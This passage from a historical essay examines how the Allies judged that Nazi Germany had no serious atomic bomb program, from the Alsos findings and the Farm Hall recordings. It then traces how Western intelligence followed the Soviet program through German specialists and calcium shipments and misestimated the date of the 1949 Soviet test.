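The most worrying discovery came in September, in the Brussels offices of Union Minière. Before the war, German companies had bought less than a ton of refined uranium a month from the firm. Since June 1940 they had taken more than 1,000 tons, and nobody in Brussels could say what they had done with it.

### What convinced Goudsmit

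Allied troops took Strasbourg in late November 1944. The Germans had appointed several nuclear physicists to its university, including Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. Weizsäcker had left, but Boris Pash, the mission's military commander, found Rudolf Fleischmann and several other scientists hiding in the city hospital, dressed as medical staff. They refused to reveal anything. Goudsmit arrived on 3 December and began reading the papers that Pash's men had collected from offices, laboratories and homes.

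Most of the papers were notes and letters between colleagues that were not secret, full of gossip and first names. They would have meant nothing to an ordinary intelligence officer, but Goudsmit could tell from them which problems the Germans were stuck on. The Germans had not separated uranium-235 in any useful quantity. In August 1944 they were still unsure how to design a reactor and were some way from a chain reaction, which Fermi had achieved in December 1942. Goudsmit concluded that they were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

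This was strong evidence because there were only two known routes to a bomb. A country without a working reactor could not be making plutonium, and one that could not enrich uranium in a laboratory was unlikely to be doing it in a factory. The letters were also hard to fake. A forger would have had to invent small talk among many physicists, get the technical details right, and plant the letters in several buildings for Goudsmit to find.

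The papers showed that German leaders had given the uranium work a high priority and that the army was taking part. But the work was still "on an academic scale", in Goudsmit's words, so the official priority had not brought the people and materials that a crash program needs. A spy who reported only the priority and the army's role might have misled readers by seeming to confirm the fears of 1942.

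Vannevar Bush, who was in France, questioned Goudsmit and was convinced by his answers. General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, then asked Bush whether the Allies should speed up their attack and accept heavier casualties to finish the war before Germany had a bomb. Bush told him that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he needed them.

### Why Groves kept looking

Groves was more cautious. He had not read the papers, and in March 1945 he wrote only that they tended to confirm "that the Germans are now behind us". Caution was reasonable, because the uranium from Belgium was still missing and the Strasbourg letters could describe only the work that the physicists who wrote them knew about. If the army or the SS had set up a second project and kept it from Weizsäcker's circle, the letters would have read the same.

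Berg made a further check in December 1944 by attending a lecture Heisenberg gave in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. Heisenberg spoke about an abstract theory of particle collisions and said at a dinner afterwards that Germany had all but lost the war. Berg did not shoot him. Houghton thinks this removed any remaining doubt, but that overstates the evidence. The head of a secret bomb project would also have lectured on something harmless. Heisenberg's gloom about the war was more informative, because a man who expected to have atomic bombs soon would have had less reason for it.

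In the spring of 1945 Alsos could check the papers against people, laboratories and uranium. Walther Bothe, a leading experimental physicist captured in Heidelberg, listed everyone he knew to be working on the project. He named only about twenty people outside his own group, though he left out the group under Kurt Diebner, an Army Ordnance physicist. In April Alsos found Diebner's laboratory at Stadtilm in the cellar of an old schoolhouse, where his staff had dug a pit for a reactor they had not built. The lack of a single leader was also evidence against a crash program. Heisenberg said in Der Spiegel's *Interview with the Spiegel Magazine* (1967) that he had never had the kind of authority Oppenheimer had in America.

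On 17 April John Lansdale, one of Groves's senior officers, found the missing uranium at a plant near Stassfurt in central Germany. About 1,100 tons of ore lay in barrels in sheds above ground. He reported that it had obviously been there a long time and that many of the barrels had broken open. His men had to take 10,000 bags from a local paper-bag factory to carry it away.

Groves waited until then to write to General Marshall that a German bomb seemed definitely impossible in this war. He explained that he could not be sure while the ore was hidden. He was right to give the ore so much weight, because the letters could not rule out a second project kept secret from Weizsäcker. Such a project would still have needed uranium, and most of Europe's supply had been found in broken barrels.

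On 23 April, the day Groves wrote that letter, Alsos captured Heisenberg's last reactor experiment in a cave at Haigerloch, in southwest Germany, where his institute had moved it from Berlin in February. The physicists had removed and hidden its uranium and heavy water, and Weizsäcker had sunk a drum of research records in the cesspool behind his house. British and American scientists measured the reactor, which was Germany's most advanced known nuclear installation, and found that it was too small to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi had achieved a chain reaction two and a half years earlier.

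Alsos found no bomb program, but it did find what German physicists were doing instead and where the uranium was. That is much better evidence that no program existed than Bush's fruitless search for hidden plants in 1942.

### The German decision of 1942

German leaders rejected an industrial effort mainly because it would take too long. In June 1942, researchers told Albert Speer that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources at hand, according to German History in Documents and Images. In an interview published by Stadt Haigerloch, the town where his last reactor stood, Heisenberg recalled telling the government that a bomb was not possible within about five years. He said the physicists already knew that the government would forbid any new development that could not be used within a year or so.

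The course of the war also gave Germany less reason to build a bomb, according to Mark Walker's account as Popp and colleagues summarize it. While Germany seemed to be winning, it did not need a revolutionary weapon. When the war began to go badly, early in 1942, Army Ordnance had to concentrate on projects that would help soon, and a bomb was several years away.

Heisenberg later recalled that the uranium work received about 5 million marks, while rockets received 200 to 300 million. Other estimates make the gap even larger. Popp and colleagues put the whole wartime nuclear program at about 10 million marks and the V-2 rocket at 2 billion. At the 1940 exchange rate, 10 million marks was $4 million. The electricity for one of the separation plants at Oak Ridge cost nearly twice that.

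The V-2 also shows that the German state could run a crash program. Speer backed it only after he had given up on an atomic bomb, and the program used some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced laborers, about a third of whom died. American scientists were right that a dictatorship could force through a huge and ruthless project, but they had expected Germany to choose the bomb.

Popp and colleagues think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb even if it had decided to. It might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940, though even then the chance of success was small. By June 1942, when the Americans were most afraid, it was too late for a German bomb to change the war, but nobody in Washington could have known that.

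### Ten scientists at Farm Hall

The British held the ten German scientists at Farm Hall, near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946. Besides Heisenberg, Weizsäcker, Hahn and Diebner, they included the chemist Paul Harteck, who had worked on separating uranium and producing heavy water, and Walther Gerlach, who had run the project since late 1943. Erich Bagge, Horst Korsching and Karl Wirtz were younger researchers. Max von Laue, a Nobel laureate, had done no uranium research.

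Microphones hidden in the walls picked up their conversations. British agents transcribed and translated only the parts they thought useful (Bernstein and Cassidy, *Bomb Apologetics*, 1995). Major T. H. Rittner, the officer in charge, condensed these into regular reports, and the first copy went to Groves.

The prisoners thought they had something to offer. In June, shortly before they moved to Farm Hall, Heisenberg told Rittner that the captured documents did not show how far the German experiments had advanced. According to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, he begged to discuss his latest theories with British and American scientists and to plan future cooperation. Heisenberg was presumably thinking of a German lead in reactors, but an officer who still feared a German bomb could have found his remarks alarming.

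On the evening of 6 August Rittner told Hahn that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, and Hahn told the others at dinner. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word "uranium". When the others said no, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and that "some dilettante in America who knows very little about it" was bluffing. Hahn told him that if the news was true, the Germans were second-raters. They all believed the news after the nine o'clock broadcast gave details of the American project, but Heisenberg still doubted that anyone could have separated uranium on such a scale.

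Heisenberg and Arthur Compton both lacked good information about the other side, so each judged it by his own country's experience. In 1942, Compton assumed that the Germans could do whatever the Americans could, and so used American plans to estimate when Germany would have a bomb. Heisenberg made the opposite mistake and assumed that the Americans could not do what had seemed impossible in Germany.

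Later that night Heisenberg tried to explain to Hahn how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. He reckoned that a neutron travels about 6 centimeters before it splits a nucleus, and that each fission releases two more neutrons. After about 80 doublings, the reaction would have split enough nuclei for an enormous explosion. Each new neutron flies off in a random direction, so the typical distance covered grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

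*radius = 6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm*

Heisenberg took this as the radius of the uranium and said it would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that a sphere of that size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry. His method was also wrong. The uranium only has to be large enough that each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission before the neutrons escape. It does not have to hold the neutrons through all 80 steps. A radius of roughly one step is enough, so the uranium needed would weigh kilograms rather than tons.

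Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed that anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. Yet Hahn remembered him giving a figure of 50 kilograms earlier, which was about right. (By mid-August the Americans had made some 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb.) Heisenberg may have heard or guessed the 50-kilogram figure without doing the calculation. On 14 August he gave his colleagues a much better calculation, though Walker notes that the result was still inaccurate.

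This confusion is very strong evidence that Germany had no crash program. The amount of uranium-235 in a bomb determines how big the separation plants must be, so a government needs a reliable figure before it can sensibly decide to build them. Frisch and Peierls had produced an estimate within days in 1940. If Germany had been building such plants, its leading theorist would almost certainly have worked out the number.

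### How far to trust the transcripts

The original German transcripts have apparently disappeared, so historians depend on English translations of passages that British officers chose. Wellerstein adds that some signs suggest the prisoners knew about the microphones. They certainly considered this. Diebner once wondered aloud whether there were any, and Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned to know "the real Gestapo methods".

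Other conversations make it unlikely that he said this for the British to overhear. On 4 August, two days before Hiroshima, Gerlach told the others how he had hidden the name of a wartime informant from Allied interrogators, and Heisenberg mentioned that he had burned his letters from another informant. They would hardly have revealed this if they had believed the British were listening.

Even if the scientists at Farm Hall spoke freely, they may not have told the truth. They worried about how their countrymen and the rest of the world would judge them, and they had reasons to deceive one another and themselves. Some also said little. Diebner, for example, ran a large part of the project but appears only briefly in the conversations about Hiroshima, so the transcripts are a poor guide to what he knew.

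Later writers also picked the passages that suited them. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* describes how Goudsmit used the recordings, without identifying them, to argue that the Germans had not understood the bomb. Groves quoted them in his 1962 memoirs to defend the decision to drop the bomb on Japan. The British released the full reports only in 1992.

### What the Germans understood and wanted

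Goudsmit believed that German science had failed, damaged by arrogance and Nazi ideology, and that Heisenberg had never understood how a bomb would work. Walker's chapter *Oversimplifications* (2024) credits Goudsmit with quickly seeing how little progress the Germans had made, but finds that some documents and his own prejudices misled him about how much the Germans understood. His feelings about Germany were also personal, because the Nazis had murdered his parents at Auschwitz.

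Heisenberg's lecture of February 1942 supports Walker on this point, because it correctly described both routes to an explosive. Walker attributes much of the confusion at Farm Hall to a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been completely outdone. Bernstein and Cassidy, who judge the Germans more harshly, find no convincing evidence that Heisenberg calculated the critical mass during the war. They conclude that the Germans knew a few general principles but had not worked on any of the hard problems of bomb design.

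A different explanation is that the physicists could have built a bomb but chose not to. Weizsäcker suggested this on the evening they heard about Hiroshima, saying they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn immediately said he did not believe that. Bagge later told Diebner that it was absurd, and that Weizsäcker could speak only for himself. Weizsäcker's earlier actions also cast doubt on his claim, because in 1940 he had told Army Ordnance that an element made in a reactor could be used as an explosive.

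Von Laue left two accounts of how this explanation arose, and they do not quite agree. In 1959 he wrote that his fellow prisoners had developed it in conversation at the table, led by Weizsäcker, and added: "I did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view." But in a letter from Farm Hall to his son, he had written that basically "none of us wanted to place such a weapon into Hitler's hands". He gave this as the last of several reasons, after the lack of resources and the belief that a bomb was a long way off.

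The claim of restraint still has defenders. The London Review of Books' *War on Heisenberg* argues that the Germans wanted a reactor, not a bomb, and reports that Goudsmit eventually apologized to Heisenberg by letter for maligning him. Gottstein, a physicist in Munich, writes that Heisenberg found a bomb possible in principle but impracticable during the war, and that he refrained from calculating precisely how much explosive it would need. Bernstein and Cassidy agree that he had not done the calculation, so the disagreement is over his reasons. *War on Heisenberg* and Gottstein both accept that he thought a bomb impracticable, which would explain the missing calculation without any moral refusal.

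Walker, who has studied some 400 secret German reports, says that whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. In his view, the Nazi state did not try in the sense of mounting an industrial effort, but the scientists did try in the sense of working as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree that the scientists tried. They argue that the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function and that nobody asked them to, so a German bomb program never started.

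The evidence best fits the view that the German physicists wanted a working reactor, knew it might lead to a bomb, and were relieved that a bomb would take too long for them to have to decide whether to build one. Their private wishes probably differed. An Allied observer in 1943 would not have needed to know them, because reluctant and enthusiastic physicists would have left the same traces: a few small laboratories and no factories.

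### What the finding changed

The discovery that Germany had no bomb did not slow the American project. By the end of 1944 the government had spent most of the money for the factories, and the first reactors at Hanford were running. In an article quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Wellerstein describes how the project gradually changed from a way to deter Germany into a way to attack Japan.

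Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was a rare exception. He had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he says he was shocked in March 1944 when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He also reasoned that if the work was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. He says in *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

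Security officers had meanwhile accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that their evidence was invented, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He had to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues therefore could not learn from his departure that he thought the original reason for the work no longer existed.

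Rotblat gathered from earlier and later conversations that others stayed for several reasons. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

The Alsos mission also continued after it had served its original purpose. Major Furman had expected to close it once it was clear that Germany had made no progress, and after Strasbourg Goudsmit wrote to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. Instead, Washington gave the mission more staff and a new task, to keep German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands. In March 1945, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, because Soviet troops would reach it first. According to Houghton,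 the Hiroshima bomb used uranium that Alsos had recovered in Belgium and France while looking for a German bomb.

Later writers, such as Haydn Belfield, have concluded that scientists can believe they are in a race that is not happening. That belief may have had very large consequences. Walker finds it hard to imagine that the United States would have spent so much on an atomic bomb without credible reports of a German project, or that the Soviet Union would have made a comparable effort without the American one.

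The dates support the usual reply that nobody could have known in 1942, at least for the original American decision, because Roosevelt approved the factories less than two weeks after the German physicists met Speer. Preston holds that the Allies remained uncertain until shortly before Germany surrendered, but the case for uncertainty is much weaker for the end of 1944, when Bush was telling Eisenhower's headquarters that there would be no German bomb. CERN Courier notes that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue at that point.

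## Tracking the Soviet crash program by supplies and people

The Americans learned the truth about Germany's nuclear program by following their armies into its laboratories, but they could not do that in the Soviet Union, where Stalin had ordered a real crash program in August 1945. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States had no agents on Soviet soil. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens to drop in by air, but the Soviet authorities caught nearly all of them immediately and shot them.

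The plants were hard to find too. In a November 1945 letter, quoted in Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Kurchatov urged Beria to build the first plutonium plant beside a lake in the Urals. Lake water could cool the reactor without cooling towers, whose clouds of steam might give the plant away. The Soviets built the plant there, near the town of Kyshtym, inside a closed city that appeared on no map.

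But the program also needed German specialists and German materials, and Western intelligence could watch both of them leave occupied Germany.

### Letters from the German specialists

In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues from the Auer company's Oranienburg plant, where they had made uranium metal for the German project. Four days after Hiroshima, London reported that Gustav Hertz had flown to Moscow about a month earlier. Hertz, a Nobel laureate, had discovered gaseous diffusion, a way of separating isotopes by passing gas through a porous barrier. By the end of the year it was clear that well over a hundred technicians were going into Soviet atomic work, grouped around a few good scientists. Henry Lowenhaupt, an analyst in the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence section, which moved to the CIA's predecessor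 early in 1947, describes the search in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*.

These departures alone were weak evidence of a crash program, because the Soviet Union was recruiting many hundreds of German and Austrian specialists for all sorts of projects, and both Riehl and Hertz left before Stalin gave his order of 20 August. Their specialties were more informative. The Soviet Union was hiring the people who had made Germany's uranium metal, so it probably wanted uranium metal, though perhaps only enough for a laboratory.

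The scientists wrote home, and American and British intelligence read the letters. Riehl gave away his location in a letter to his former secretary, postmarked 7 October 1946 at Elektrostal, a steel town about 40 miles east of Moscow. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist whom the Russians had flown to Moscow for a job interview without his consent, confirmed that he had met Riehl at Elektrostal and said Riehl was producing uranium in quantity with electric furnaces. Krebs had turned the job down, and the Russians had let him go home to East Germany, but he then fled west. A search of the files then found a British report that three rail cars of uranium ore had gone to Elektrostal from the Joachimsthal mines.

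The postmark, the witness and the ore report reached the West by separate routes, so together they were strong evidence that Elektrostal had a uranium factory. After four German scientists defected in this way, the Soviets stopped telling East Germans anything about their colleagues in Russia. They also strictly censored every letter and gave all the scientists the same Moscow post box as a return address.

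The Germans knew little about the weapons work itself. Bukharin writes that Soviet officials kept them out of it, partly because most of them would eventually go home and talk. Many were near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, studying ways to separate uranium-235, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. Their letters could therefore show who was working on what, but not how close Kurchatov was to a bomb.

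In 1951, British analysts used descriptions of the weather in the letters to narrow down the location of Hans Born's group. Born, who studied the effects of radiation on living things, had left Elektrostal with his group in 1948, and nobody in the West knew where they had gone. The censors had cut so much that the letters were mostly about the weather. For each of about a dozen days, the analysts compared descriptions by known members of the group with the weather charts and marked every hilly part of the Soviet Union that matched. Only one area was common to all the maps, a stretch of the Urals reaching 100 to 200 miles north and south of Sverdlovsk.

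The method works because each new day's weather rules out more places. If each day's weather had matched half the possible area, independently of the other days, twelve maps would have left only about 1/4,000 of the area (½ multiplied by itself twelve times). The real maps left much more, since neighboring places tend to have the same weather.

A traveler named Rintelen helped the analysts narrow the area. He wrote that he had spent 10 December in a city with an underground railway, which could only be Moscow. He reached another large town on the 12th, took a five-hour train the next evening, and arrived on the 14th after a two-hour bus ride. The analysts searched the railway timetables for a journey that required an overnight stay in the large town. The best fit was an afternoon train from Sverdlovsk that reached Kyshtym five hours later, which put Born's group some 20 to 30 miles from Kyshtym.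 Former prisoners of war who had worked with the Germans confirmed the location when they came home in the mid-1950s. The group had been close to the reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, but the British did not work this out until two years after the bomb exploded.

The CIA found Kurchatov's own laboratory from even simpler sources, a newspaper clipping and a telephone book. The clipping, from 1944, gave an address for "Laboratory No. 2 of the Academy of Sciences". CIA staff rearranged the 1951 Moscow telephone book by number and by street address, and found several hundred people listed there, including Kurchatov and Flerov. Flerov had himself inferred a secret American project in 1942 from the names missing from journals.

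### Calcium from Bitterfeld

Supplies produced much better evidence about the size of the program. In Berlin in December 1946, a chemical engineer volunteered that his former workplace, a huge chemical works at Bitterfeld in the Soviet zone of Germany, had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. He wrongly believed that calcium slowed neutrons. But Lowenhaupt recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that his section had been waiting for such a lead, because it knew that the Auer company had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into metal.

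Calcium turns a uranium compound into metal by removing the oxygen or fluorine. This takes two calcium atoms for each uranium atom, and the two together weigh about a third as much as the uranium. A ton of calcium can therefore produce at most three tons of uranium metal, or about two tons after the usual losses. By mid-January 1947, Western intelligence had confirmed the tip and learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, enough to make about 60 tons of uranium metal.

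Lowenhaupt's colleagues then did what the scientists of 1942 had seldom done and looked hard for an innocent explanation. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons of calcium a month for radio tubes, at 95 percent purity, and some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. The German navy and air force had used a calcium compound to inflate balloons. None of these customers needed 30 tons a month of a metal so pure that the plant had to distill it. In the United States, the two firms that made calcium produced only three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. The Soviet order came to 360 tons a year, roughly a hundred times as much. (Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, gives three to five tons as total American production, but one of the firms was selling most of its calcium to the Atomic Energy Commission.)

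The calcium's purity was as strong a sign of a reactor program as its quantity. Traces of boron in reactor fuel absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. The Soviet specifications for the calcium allowed less than one part per million of boron, a limit that would be unnecessary for making railway bearings. Late in 1947 the chemist Frank Spedding, an authority on uranium metal, analyzed samples from Bitterfeld and found the distilled calcium good enough for American reactors.

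Such an order would have been very unlikely without a large reactor program, because no laboratory needed 60 tons of uranium a month. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of the order at 70 percent if the Soviets were building big plutonium reactors and at 2 percent if they were not. The likelihood ratio is 35, which would raise the probability of a reactor program from 50 percent to 97 percent. The German orders for heavy water in 1942 had a ratio close to 1, because a laboratory would have placed them too.

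It took longer to learn where the calcium went. The engineer in Berlin had named Zaporozhe, a city on the Dnieper, but that turned out to be where some equipment for making magnesium was sent. Other reports mentioned Leningrad, Kiev and Magnitogorsk. Then the CIA's secret-collection branch found a source with access to the plant's records, who brought out papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for a post box at Elektrostal. Riehl, the ore and the calcium had now all been traced to the same town. Lowenhaupt thought this proved that Elektrostal had a factory making uranium in quantity, and that the Soviets were at least trying to build a large reactor for plutonium.

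A British agent at Bitterfeld soon supplied monthly shipping figures for each box. By 1948, Lowenhaupt writes, the British knew as much about the technical side of the calcium work as the Russians did. Eric Welsh, the head of British atomic intelligence, planned to sabotage the work by slipping boron into the calcium, and the Americans provided a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well. But the plant stopped distilling for a year, the agent lost his nerve, and the Soviets tested their bomb before anyone had used the boron.

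Soviet officials also bought equipment in New York. A Lieutenant Colonel Sidenko had handled the German scientists' mail in Berlin, and a man of the same name joined the Soviet trade mission in New York in December 1946. The CIA later identified about $3 million worth of his group's purchases as apparently meant for the atomic program. They included the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium ore waste, which would make little sense for a country that expected to have hardly any ore. But American analysts needed the help of a Soviet defector in 1950 to work out who Sidenko was.

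### Why analysts trusted the geologists

On 1 June 1947 Lowenhaupt's section reported that the calcium appeared to indicate two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, equal to two of the Hanford reactors. In the same report, the section said the Soviets had too little uranium to run them. It estimated that they had 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, all of which would be gone in less than four years at 60 tons a month.

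The analysts therefore had two conflicting measures of the same program, and they believed the one based on ore. That measure came from prewar geological surveys, which looked like solid science. It also fitted with a closely guarded secret, which was that Groves had brought 97 percent of the world's known uranium under Anglo-American control, according to Gordin.

But known uranium was a small part of what existed. Before the war uranium was mainly useful for making a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it. Steury writes that by 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. The ore was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the best Western ore was at least 50 percent, but a government willing to devote enough labor to it could use it.

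The prewar surveys were weak evidence of absence, like Bush's 1942 survey of German power stations. If they would have missed usable Soviet deposits 70 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio for finding none is 0.7, which lowers an even chance that such deposits exist only to 41 percent. The people who ordered the calcium presumably knew far more about Soviet ore than any foreign geologist. Lowenhaupt later called it "hubris" that he and his colleagues never considered that the Soviets might know what they were doing and that the ore estimate might be too low.

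The analysts had some reason for caution, since an order shows what a customer hopes to make, and many large projects fall short. The first Soviet production reactor had a power of only 100 megawatts. Soviet reactors together reached perhaps 700 or 800 megawatts in the mid-1950s, so the calcium had roughly indicated the program's eventual size but not when it would get there.

Even if the ore estimate had been right, a shortage of ore would have limited how many bombs the Soviets could build but should hardly have affected the date of the first one. In 1949 the analysts assumed that each ton of uranium in a reactor would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. At that rate, the 6.3 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb would require 16 to 32 tons of uranium. The analysts also estimated that two reactors of the Hanford type would need about 200 tons to start up. By their own count, the Soviets already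 had more than 400 tons as oxide in 1947.

### More precise and less accurate

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which began under the agency's predecessor, was responsible for the government's best estimate of when the Soviets would have a bomb. These are the main estimates from that office and the groups it worked with.

| Date of the estimate | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
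|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| 15 December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

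The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, five days after the next-to-last of these estimates. The earliest estimate rested on very little evidence, but the near end of its range missed by only four months. After nearly three more years of work, the analysts had settled on a date almost four years too late. Steury writes that the projections became "more precise but less accurate". Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did somewhat better. In July 1948 it forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, although it too relied mainly on the supposed shortage of uranium.

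The estimate of June 1947 shows how the analysts got their earliest date. They believed that the Soviets had at most a very small pilot reactor, like the one Fermi had started on 2 December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, about two years and seven months later. If the Soviets worked equally fast, their first test would come in January 1950:

*earliest Soviet test = first Soviet reactor + 2 years 7 months*

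A similar formula had produced a false German timetable in 1942, but the Soviet program was real, and here the formula worked surprisingly well. The mistake was in the starting date. The first Soviet reactor started operating in Moscow on 25 December 1946. Adding the time the Americans took from first reactor to first bomb test gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual Soviet test. Some of this was luck, because stolen designs sped up the Soviet program while a ruined economy slowed it down. Still, Steury goes too far when he writes that American experience did not offer a valid timeline.

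The calcium's purity requirements also offered a clue to the right starting date. In November 1946 the Soviets had sent Bitterfeld requirements based only on theory. In February 1947 they replaced them with much more realistic ones. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to measurements on a small mock-up that could not sustain a chain reaction. The Soviets already had a working reactor by then, and Lowenhaupt later concluded that this was why they had changed the requirements. He estimated that his section's guesses were six months late.

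An error of six months cannot explain why the most probable date became 1953, which Steury attributes to a belief that the West had cut the Soviets off from both uranium and equipment. In March 1948 analysts judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory apparatus. The export controls did cause some trouble, such as when the American command in Germany stopped vacuum pumps and a special steel that the calcium plant needed from being shipped to the Soviet zone. But Lowenhaupt doubted that anyone could tell how much the controls had slowed the Soviet program, if at all. The analysts had assumed that their government's policy was working and used that assumption to estimate when the Soviets would have a bomb.

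They also treated the date as more certain each time they repeated it. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1 July 1949), which brought together several agencies, kept the date of mid-1953. Its main change was to add that the earliest possible date was mid-1951 if the Soviets were using only one method to make fissile material. The Soviets were relying only on plutonium, and they tested their bomb eight weeks later.

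The Air Force was already watching for a test, regardless of the estimated date. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army chief of staff, had given it the job of detecting foreign nuclear tests, and by the spring of 1949 its aircraft were making routine flights with filters to catch radioactive dust. Burr (2009) recounts that one of these flights, from Japan to Alaska on 3 September, set off the system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, but this time further flights and laboratory analysis showed that the dust came from a plutonium bomb. Tracking the German scientists had not produced a good date for the test, but Lowenhaupt says that its early results had encouraged the Air Force to start watching two years before anyone expected one.

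Truman announced the test on 23 September. In October, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that he didn't think the agency had been taken by surprise, since it had been wrong by only "a few months". That was fair only if measured against the earliest date the agency had thought possible. The committee's chairman then read out the estimate of mid-1953, and Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

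### Who was to blame?

Within a week of Truman's announcement, Willard Machle, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA, complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He meant that estimates of Soviet uranium had relied entirely on geological reasoning from prewar data. The figures support his complaint. The belief that ore was scarce led analysts to discount the calcium, and it probably did more than anything else to push their estimated date for the first Soviet bomb back to 1953.

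Steury suggests that the analysts, who were mostly physicists and engineers, were used to hard data and uncomfortable with reports from secret sources. This explanation does not fit the calcium case very well, because the sources had supplied metal samples, shipping papers and a count of the boxes, which were harder data than a guess about undiscovered ore. Burr writes that the Office of Reports and Estimates failed to consider the calcium, but Lowenhaupt recalls that his group's figures went into the estimates of 1948 and 1949 as fast as the group could compile them. The estimate of June 1947 also discussed the calcium at length, so the analysts knew about the evidence and overruled it.

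They were much worse at allowing for the help the Soviets had received. Soviet scientists had the Smyth report, the spies' material and, above all, the knowledge that a bomb would work. Steury notes that as late as July 1950, some months after Fuchs's arrest, the CIA still did not believe that Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project had helped the Soviet program.

The office also gave the subject little attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its staff were busy with the Berlin blockade, the Italian elections and the question of whether Stalin wanted war. They answered that question well, judging that he was unlikely to attack the West.

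Houghton puts most of the blame on organization. After the war the government broke up the centralized system that Groves had run, and several agencies then collected information piecemeal. The analysts scattered among these agencies had nothing close to a complete picture, so they based their estimates on the American and German experience. Poor intelligence made the Soviet threat look distant, which made improving it seem less urgent.

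Houghton's reviewers in the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues were not convinced. Timothy McDonnell argues that access better explains the difference between the two cases, because the Soviet Union was closed to the Americans and conquered Germany was not. Joshua Rovner points out that central control helps only if someone in the system has a better answer that isn't getting through. Houghton's own evidence shows that no agency had a better answer. A powerful chief might have made the wrong estimate harder to challenge.

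Groves would most likely have been the chief, and his forecasts were among the worst. Gordin quotes three from the autumn of 1945. In September, Groves expected a Soviet bomb in seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October, he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years. In November, he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20, if they worked in complete secrecy. Houghton (2014) recalls in *(W)Archives* that President Truman thought the Soviets would never build a bomb.

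The calcium case gives Houghton's thesis little support either. Army interviewers, British agents, the CIA, a university chemist and an American manufacturer all contributed to the analysis, and the results reached the people who wrote the estimates. The British wanted the Americans to leave Bitterfeld alone, but this friction did not keep the important facts from the analysts.

Nancy Gallagher, another reviewer, blames the exclusion of scientists who disagreed. Several scientists and diplomats had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. She argues that Groves and others who wanted to keep the American monopoly shut such people out, because the expectation of a slow Soviet program strengthened the case against sharing control of atomic energy. Some outside scientists did make better forecasts. In October 1945 Szilard told Congress that the Soviets might need six years,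 and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz published an estimate of five. Both pointed to about 1951, late but much closer than 1953.

However, bringing the scientists back might not have been enough. Oppenheimer, whom Gallagher describes as one of the most knowledgeable, wrote in April 1948 that he expected the Soviets to be without a bomb "for a long time to come". That year Arthur Compton said they would need at least four years and that he would not be surprised if they had none before 1970. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give later dates for a Soviet bomb. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and took it as a reason for confidence, while outsiders such as Bethe and Seitz mostly considered how hard the physics was.

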